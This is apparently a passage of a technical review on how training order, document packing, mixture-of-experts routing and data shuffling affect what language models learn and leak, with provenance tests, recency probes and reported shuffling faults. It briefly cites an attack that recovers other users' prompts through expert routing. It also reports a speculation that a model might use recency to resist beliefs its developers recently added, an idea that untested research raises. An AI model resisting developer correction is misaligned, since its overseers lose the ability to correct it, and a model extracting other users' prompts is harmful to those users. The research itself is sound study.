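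Stella Biderman, first author on the Pythia paper, now accepts that order matters. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says that later work with better methods confirmed the original prediction. It also cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, so recency and repetition aren't the only influences.

*Hubble* (2025) inserted passages such as biographies and test questions at different phases of pretraining. It found that models can forget sensitive text if they don't keep seeing it, so it recommends placing such text early in pretraining.

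Developers may want to place useful data where a model will retain it best. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, used the final weights of models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters to measure the loss on batches from every stage of training. Placing high-quality data at the stages where this loss was lowest significantly improved performance. The order affected how well the models learned the content, but by the definition used here, the models weren't exploiting the order.

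### Using training order to identify a model

A company that suspects a rival of using a modified copy of its model can check the rival's model for traces of the order in which the original was trained. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. A palimpsest is a manuscript whose earlier writing remains faintly visible under later writing, as traces of early training remain under later updates.

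Potts shows that a language model's loss can be lower on examples it saw more recently. After 80,000 steps, one model had the lowest average loss on examples from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Its loss was highest on examples from step 100,000, which it hadn't yet seen. A model trained on the data in a different order showed no such ranking.

The test takes examples $x_i$ that the company's model saw at times $t_i$, and calculates the rank correlation

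$$\rho\left(\log \frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right),$$

where $\mu(x_i)$ is the probability that the suspect model gives to an example. Dividing by $\mu_0(x_i)$, the probability from an unrelated reference model, corrects for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. If the company shuffled its data and the suspect model is unrelated to its training run, any correlation is due to chance, so the p-value is exact. Unlike the contamination test described earlier, this one scores each example separately and doesn't depend on a preference for a particular order within a prompt.

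The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can use a very large number of examples. A correlation of $\rho$ measured over $n$ examples is roughly $\rho\sqrt n$ standard deviations from zero. With 1,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 is only 0.3 standard deviations from zero, which is indistinguishable from chance. With a million examples, it is ten standard deviations away, and the p-value is about $10^{-23}$. Training order can therefore identify a model even if it has almost no effect on how well the model remembers any one text.

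Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The test could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of pretraining. It also strongly suggested that Pythia's developers had mislabeled a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model was supposedly trained on data without duplicates, but it had apparently learned from the original data, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

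The main test requires the original training order and the suspect model's token probabilities, though the tester can estimate the probabilities from sampled answers. If only text from the suspect model is available, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive version needs only a few hundred, but the tester has to retrain copies of the original model on reshuffled data. According to Potts, pilot experiments did not produce a practical way to detect a model that had learned only from another model's outputs.

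These results are the best evidence that training order can be recovered after large-scale pretraining. However, they come from averages over many examples, and the correlations are far too weak to determine when a model saw any particular text.

### Activations that line up in training order

Fine-tuning can leave a much clearer trace of training order. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string, such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about the person in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, for five epochs each.

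A typical training example was a question about when "sjdhf" was born, followed by the answer. To test the model, the researchers asked a new question, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded the model's activations before it answered. They averaged the activations for each of the six groups and projected the averages onto a plane. The averages lay almost on a straight line, in training order.

The researchers chose the main axis of the plane to separate the first group from the last, so those two would be expected to be far apart, but this choice did not force the other four groups into the correct order. An axis based only on the fifth and sixth groups also put all six in order. Four training runs, each with different aliases, produced roughly parallel lines. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

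Averages can line up even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a *probe* to distinguish people in the first group from those in the last. A probe is a simple classifier, and this one used only the activations. It was right for just over 90% of people it hadn't been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%. Neighboring groups were harder to separate, especially early ones.

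The probe performed at chance in three controls, which mixed all six groups from the start of fine-tuning, used a model with no fine-tuning, or shuffled the probe's labels. The probe therefore couldn't identify the group from the aliases alone. The effect also occurred in three Qwen2.5 models, and probes reached about 85% on Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. The result was the same when the model saw more varied examples only once, so the effect didn't require repetition.

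### Is it a record of time?

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the six groups again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, so the direction doesn't record when the model *first* saw something. Retraining sometimes moved neighboring groups too and reversed their order.

Extending one stage from 5 to 15 epochs also moved its group farther toward the recent end. This shift wouldn't occur if the direction encoded only time, so the direction may partly reflect how familiar an alias is to the model.

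Recency alone can't explain the effect of mixed training either. The researchers trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six groups shuffled together, which made every group equally recent. The probe's accuracy in separating the first group from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%, but most of the drop came in the first few epochs, and accuracy then stayed nearly level. The six averages also remained in their original order. The researchers suggest that training didn't remove the difference because it did no harm, but they don't settle exactly what the direction represents.

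Greater confidence about recent aliases does not seem to explain most of the probes' ability to tell early aliases from late ones. The researchers trained probes on subsets of the data in which early and late aliases had nearly the same distributions of six activation statistics, such as overall size. They did the same for seven statistics of the model's predictions, including measures of confidence. At most token positions, neither kind of matching lowered accuracy more than randomly discarding the same amount of data. Matching measures of confidence over several tokens lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions but left most of the signal.

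The blog post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* offers a related explanation. In the same Llama model, a linear function of the activations could estimate how strongly the model had predicted the current token. If the model predicts the later tokens of a recent alias better, a probe could use that difference. The matching experiments also covered some statistics about previous tokens, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation, though it remains possible.

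The signal also appears to be tied more to people than to individual training examples. In a separate experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe could identify the stage in which a question appeared only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

### Training a model to report the stage

A probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model can use it to produce an answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model fine-tuned in two stages could do so. They trained it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. The model was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of this extra training, compared with 50% for guessing.

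The model could therefore learn to report its training order. But the extra training gave it the correct stage for thousands of aliases, much as the researchers had provided labels to train the probe, so the result doesn't show that a model without this training would answer correctly when asked. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could report the order of its pretraining data, which would be harder because pretraining usually has no comparable sequence of separate stages.

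### Recovering a document before it returns

Training order can also affect a model's predictions when the model hasn't been trained to report that order. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia models on news articles in a fixed order that repeated every epoch. They took ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next, and never put two articles in the same context.

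Normally, a model gradually forgets an article as it trains on others. In a run that repeated 100 articles in the same order, the loss on the first article rose at first, peaked around the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the first article returned, the model with one billion parameters had undone more than half of the forgetting from its second epoch. The researchers call this *anticipatory recovery*. When they shuffled the other articles every epoch, the loss kept rising until the first article returned.

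They measured the effect with a recovery score,

$$\text{RS} = \frac{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\text{after}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{after}}$ is the loss just after training on an article, $\ell_{\max}$ is its highest value before the article returns, and $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the loss just before it returns. If the loss rises from 1 to 3 and then falls to 2, the score is 0.5, because the model has recovered half of what it forgot.

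Recovery increased sharply between the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and was stronger still in larger ones. It also occurred, more weakly, in models that started from random weights. The repeating order gave a clear advantage when the researchers measured the loss on each article just before training on it, averaged over the second to fifth epochs:

| Parameters in the Pythia model | Same order every epoch | Shuffled every epoch |
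|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

Articles returned after one epoch on average under both schedules, so shorter gaps don't explain the fixed order's advantage. But the advantage depends on the next article being the expected one. Like the online accuracies on landmark photographs, these losses partly measure how well a model's recent updates suit the data that comes next.

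Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated training makes the model represent neighboring articles more similarly. They illustrate this with a toy model in which a slowly changing matrix $P$ gives each article $x_i$ a position $P x_i$, and a vector $w$ stands for weights that adapt quickly. In the simplest version, the loss is $\frac12\|P x_i - w\|^2$. Each training step first moves the article's position slightly toward $w$,

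$$P x_i \leftarrow P x_i - \alpha \|x_i\|^2 (P x_i - w),$$

and then sets $w$ equal to the new position. When the next article arrives, $w$ is still at the position of the one before it, so the next article moves toward its predecessor. If the order repeats, these small moves add up and the articles gradually form a ring. The last article is next to the first, so $w$ approaches the first article again before the model trains on it. Shuffling gives each article new neighbors every epoch, so the moves don't build up in the same way.

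The real models showed a similar pattern. In a low-dimensional projection, the last-layer weights of the one-billion-parameter model followed a spiral with one turn per epoch. Training on an article also helped with the previous article nearly as much as with the next one, which suggests that the model had learned which articles were neighbors more than which came first. The toy model doesn't explain why recovery is stronger in language models than in the image models Yang and colleagues tested.

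### Evidence that models use order unprompted

A 2026 follow-up, *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?*, found that models anticipated upcoming data during pretraining on an artificial stream. They trained on examples of one class for several steps, then on another class, in a predictable sequence. Their predictions began to suit the next class before it arrived, and this was linked to a lower training loss. The models achieved a substantial fraction of the advantage available to a model that explicitly learned the order of the classes.

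The effect also appeared when the next class depended on the previous two. Suppose C comes after A and then B, but E comes after D and then B. Making B similar to its neighbors isn't enough to predict whether C or E comes next, so the weights must also retain some trace of the class before B. The follow-up attributes anticipation to gradient descent's tendency to align the gradients of classes that are adjacent in training.

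This is the closest evidence that models use their training order unprompted, because nobody told them to predict the schedule. They also learned from presentation, since no single example contains the order of the classes. However, both studies used schedules with a strong, repeated pattern. Large-scale pretraining normally shuffles the data and repeats little of it, so models have much less to anticipate. Yang and colleagues mostly took ten gradient steps on each article. With one step, which is closer to normal pretraining, they found slight anticipation when they raised the learning rate.

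Using the order while training continues is also different from using it to answer a question after training ends. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a model might use recency to choose between conflicting facts, or to recognize and resist beliefs that developers recently added through fine-tuning. They found no evidence that models do either, and say they can't claim that models use the recency signal in normal operation. Researchers could test this by teaching a model conflicting facts at different stages of training, then altering its activations along the recency direction to see whether its answer changes.

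## Can packing, routing or poor shuffling leak information in pretraining?

Large language models avoid several of the problems described so far because they usually normalize each token separately and train on shuffled text with little repetition.

But examples can affect one another in other ways during pretraining. Programs join unrelated documents into one sequence, some networks make tokens compete for the same components, and trillions of tokens may be poorly shuffled. The best evidence that a language model exploited such a leak comes from an experiment on competing tokens in a model with two billion parameters. No study appears to have shown a model as large as the leading commercial ones exploiting any of these leaks.

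### Several documents in one sequence

Language models train on sequences of a fixed length, often several thousand tokens, and most web pages are shorter. Developers therefore use *packing*, which joins documents end to end, with a marker between them, until the sequence is full. With ordinary *causal masking*, the model predicts each token from everything earlier in the sequence, including other documents. *Intra-document masking* hides those documents. For token $j$ of document $i$, the model learns

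$$P(d_{ij} \mid d_1, \ldots, d_{i-1},\, d_{i1}, \ldots, d_{i(j-1)}) \quad \text{without the mask and} \quad P(d_{ij} \mid d_{i1}, \ldots, d_{i(j-1)}) \quad \text{with it.}$$

Suppose a sequence contains a recipe followed by a press release. Without the mask, the model can attend to the recipe while predicting the press release, but the recipe doesn't help. If the first document is instead the same press release from another website, the model can predict the second almost perfectly by copying the first. This lowers the loss, although the model has learned little about press releases.

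In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens of web pages, code, books and other text. The models differed only in how documents shared a sequence. The table gives their perplexity on held-out documents, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

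| Documents in each sequence | 2,048-token sequences | 8,192-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from all sources | 9.17 | 9.07 |
| Random, from a single source | 8.83 | 8.85 |
| Similar, from a single source | 8.55 | 8.29 |
| Masked from one another | 8.41 | 8.08 |

Masking gave the lowest perplexity at both lengths and made training about 4% slower. The improvement was largest for code, where perplexity fell from 7.50 to 5.01 with the longer sequences.

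Zhao and colleagues scored each test document on its own, which matches how the masked model was trained but not how the others were. That mismatch may explain part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why the masked model also answered more factual questions correctly from memory after 48 demonstrations (11.0%, compared with 8.0% for random packing).

They also placed an unrelated 256-token document before the one the unmasked models were predicting, and measured how much attention the models paid to it. At 256 tokens into the second document, 45–52% of the attention still went to the first. Spreading attention evenly over all the tokens would give 50%, so the models had apparently not learned to ignore the unrelated text.

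But the figure may overstate how much of that text they used. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training the open model SmolLM3, explains that transformers often attend heavily to the first few tokens of a sequence even when those tokens mean nothing. Here, the first tokens belonged to the unrelated document. In any case, the unrelated document was a distraction rather than something to exploit, because a randomly chosen document contains almost no useful information about the text that follows it.

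Other developers have found smaller effects. Hugging Face compared masked and unmasked training on a model with about one billion parameters and got identical loss curves and almost identical benchmark scores. According to the playbook, Llama 3's developers saw little effect with short sequences but a significant benefit when they extended the model to long ones. The playbook also describes the SkyLadder study, which found a benefit similar to Zhao and colleagues' but attributed it to the shorter contexts that masking produces. The size of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the data and sequence length, and its cause is still uncertain.

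Masking is now common anyway, partly because it saves computation on long sequences. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* announcement cites work by Zhao and colleagues as the reason for using it. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the documentation for the software behind the OLMo models, describes packing both with and without the mask.

### Related documents and near-duplicates

Instead of hiding the other documents, a developer can choose more useful ones. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, found the ten most similar documents for each of 235 million web documents. They then built a path that moved from each document to a similar one not yet used, and cut the path into sequences of 8,192 tokens. This put related pages together without repeating any. They compared models trained on the same 306 billion tokens in random and related groupings:

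| Test | Random | Related |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, average of six tests | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents | 10.5 | 21.9 |
| TriviaQA, with relevant passages provided | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 48.0 |
| Following a passage that contradicts what the model has learned | 39.6 | 45.8 |

The models trained on related documents grouped together became better at using text in their context and slightly worse at recalling facts. Their training loss was also lower, but this is weak evidence of improvement because related documents make each other easier to predict. Their lower perplexity on randomly ordered test documents is stronger evidence, because it shows that the grouping improved skills that carry over to ungrouped text.

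The benefit of grouping related documents depended on removing near-duplicates. In a smaller experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models, perplexity on Wikipedia was 8.2 with random grouping and 7.3 with related grouping. When Shi and colleagues left near-duplicates in the data, perplexity with related grouping rose to 8.3. They suggest that models "might merely copy" from the earlier document, which would make training unstable.

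That explanation is plausible, because searching for similar documents is also good at grouping duplicates. But leaving duplicates in also makes the training text less varied. Keeping the duplicates but putting them in separate sequences would show how much of the damage came from copying.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that grouping related documents and masking have different strengths. With 8,192-token sequences, the masked model scored highest on five of six tests of reading and using retrieved passages. The model trained on similar documents scored highest on HotpotQA, with 14.5% compared with 12.6%.

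Related documents also repeat rare words, a property called burstiness that Chan and colleagues had linked to in-context learning in experiments with handwritten characters. Zhao and colleagues found that burstiness couldn't fully explain their results. The masked model and the one trained on random documents from a single source were trained on equally bursty 8,192-token sequences. The mask kept the first model from using any repetition between documents, yet it averaged 71.2% on classification from demonstrations, compared with 66.0% for the other.

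### Experts that choose their tokens

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A router scores each token for each expert. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two main ways to use these scores. In *token choice*, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. In *expert choice*, each expert takes a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens. Expert choice keeps all the experts equally busy, but it makes tokens compete with one another.

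Suppose an expert can take two of the four tokens in a sequence. The table gives its scores for two sentences that start the same way:

| Sentence | First token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token | Tokens the expert takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank raised rates | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | "bank" and "raised" |
| The bank was muddy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | "was" and "muddy" |

The word "bank" has the same score in both sentences, but the expert processes it only in the first. Later layers can detect this difference, which gives the model a clue that the next word is "raised" and not "was". The clue exists in training because the model processes the whole sentence at once. When the model writes its own text, the clue is gone because the next word doesn't exist yet. With token choice, "bank" would go to the same experts in both sentences.

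If the experts pick tokens from the whole batch, tokens in other sequences can displace "bank" too. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack that uses this dependence to recover another user's text from the same batch.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the choices could carry. If each token goes to $K$ of $N$ experts on average, and $R = K/N$, the maximum for one layer is more than

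$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. With two of 16 experts, $R$ is 1/8 and the formula gives $2 \log_2 7$, or 5.6 bits. Nine such layers could carry over 50 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15. This is the capacity of the channel, though, and a trained model might use very little of it.

To test whether a model would use this signal, Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, varying the size of the group of tokens from which the experts chose. The training loss was abnormally low, by about 10%, with groups of 512 tokens (a quarter of a sequence), but not with groups of 2,048 or 8,192. In a small group, each later token has more influence on which earlier ones the experts take, so the signal should be easier to use.

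They then shuffled tokens across the batch before forming the groups, so that a token no longer competed mainly with its neighbors, and the abnormal drop largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the model had learned to use information about later tokens, because shuffling changed which tokens competed but not the text. Wang and colleagues say the leak destroys a model's ability to generalize, but they don't report testing the model with later tokens hidden. The experiment also can't rule out a smaller leak in the larger groups.

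Token choice avoids this leak but can overload popular experts. The usual solution adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, which can interfere with learning. Wang and colleagues instead add a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when selecting experts, and adjust it after every batch:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \,\operatorname{sign}(\bar c - c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens the expert has just processed, $\bar c$ is the average over all experts, and $u$ is a small constant. Overloaded experts become less attractive in the next batch. Using the current sequence's counts would leak information about later tokens again, so the bias depends only on earlier batches.

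*Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) proposes changes to the scoring in expert choice that are meant to reduce the leak. Many recent open models use token choice instead, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, two of the four models studied in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that also balances its experts by updating biases. Tokens can still compete under token choice, because some versions limit how many tokens an expert can accept and drop the rest.

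### Rounding differences between batches

The rounding differences between batch sizes can change a language model's answer even when nothing has leaked. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters, and batch size can change that order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

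This effect can occur even when the other prompts in the batch contain nothing relevant. Batching software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size removes the effect, but the output of a model with expert-choice routing would still depend on the rest of its batch.

One way to distinguish a real leak from rounding differences is to replace the other prompts in a batch with different ones of the same length. In an ordinary transformer, rounding should stay the same, so a change in the output would suggest a leak. In a mixture-of-experts model, the replacements can change how many tokens each expert processes, which may change the rounding. Repeating the test with more precise arithmetic helps in that case because it shrinks rounding differences but not the effect of a real leak.

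### When shuffling goes wrong

Shuffling faults in large training runs usually appear as strange behavior in the training loss. The open-model project Marin describes one such fault in a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model. Late in training, near step 190,000, the training loss suddenly shifted to a different level and stayed there, while validation loss remained stable. That pattern normally follows a change in the training data mixture, but the developers hadn't changed it.

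They suspected the formula that shuffled the data. To avoid storing a huge list, the program calculated the record at position $x$ as

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the number of records and $a$ shares no factor with $N$. Every record comes up exactly once, but the order may be far from random. With a million records and $a = 3$, for example, the program reads every third record from the beginning of the file to the end, then goes back for the ones it skipped. A batch of 8,192 sequences, the size Marin used, would come from less than 2.5% of the file. If neighboring records are similar, so are the examples in each batch.

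Marin's program drew from each data source separately, in fixed proportions. This kept the mix of sources stable but couldn't prevent similar records within a source from appearing together. Sampling this way had seemed to make a poor shuffle less risky.

The developers went back to step 160,000 and switched to a *Feistel shuffle*. This method splits the binary digits of each position into two halves and scrambles them in several rounds, which gives a much more irregular order without a stored list. The shift did not return. The new run's average benchmark score was also higher, at 65.2 compared with 63.0, but the developers had also replaced some of the mathematics data and added code, so the shuffle may explain little of the improvement. Stable validation loss supports their diagnosis, but they could have tested it directly by listing the documents in the batches around step 190,000.

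Hugging Face found a different fault at the start of SmolLM3's training. The loss became noisier after the team replaced the data loader. The new loader shuffled documents but read all the sequences of a document in a row, so one long, low-quality code file could fill an entire batch. The team then shuffled individual sequences before training, with a different order for each epoch, and the loss was smooth when they restarted.

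Arcee's developers addressed a similar problem in Trinity Large by adding a new document buffer partway through training. According to a passage of their report that Alifatisk quotes on a forum, the buffer reduced batch unevenness by a factor of 4.23 and variation between steps by a factor of 2.4. The developers caution that the data also changed between the two phases. Guide Labs' *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises* gives less detail, but says that shuffling by shards can make training chaotic and that uniformly shuffling the whole dataset fixes this.

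These accounts show that poor shuffling can disturb training even when developers watch it closely. None of them tested whether the model had used the order to predict upcoming text. Similar batches in a row could lower the training loss because the latest updates would suit the next batch. But one would also expect noisy or shifting loss if the data simply became harder or easier.

### Planned changes in the data

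Developers also deliberately change the data mix during training. SmolLM3 trained on 8 trillion tokens of general web text, code and mathematics, then on 2 trillion with better code and mathematics, and finally on 1.1 trillion that included worked reasoning problems. Saving the best data for the end isn't necessarily ideal. Bergsma and colleagues found that when the learning rate falls in steps, the final model can fit data from well before the end of training better than the last data it saw.

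Such a schedule resembles a curriculum and is meant to improve what the model learns from the text, but it can mislead someone who studies the model later. SmolLM3 trained on certain reasoning datasets only in the final stage, so a text's subject and style partly indicate when the model trained on it. A probe that appears to detect training time from the model's activations might therefore only be detecting mathematics. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare texts of the same kind from different stages.
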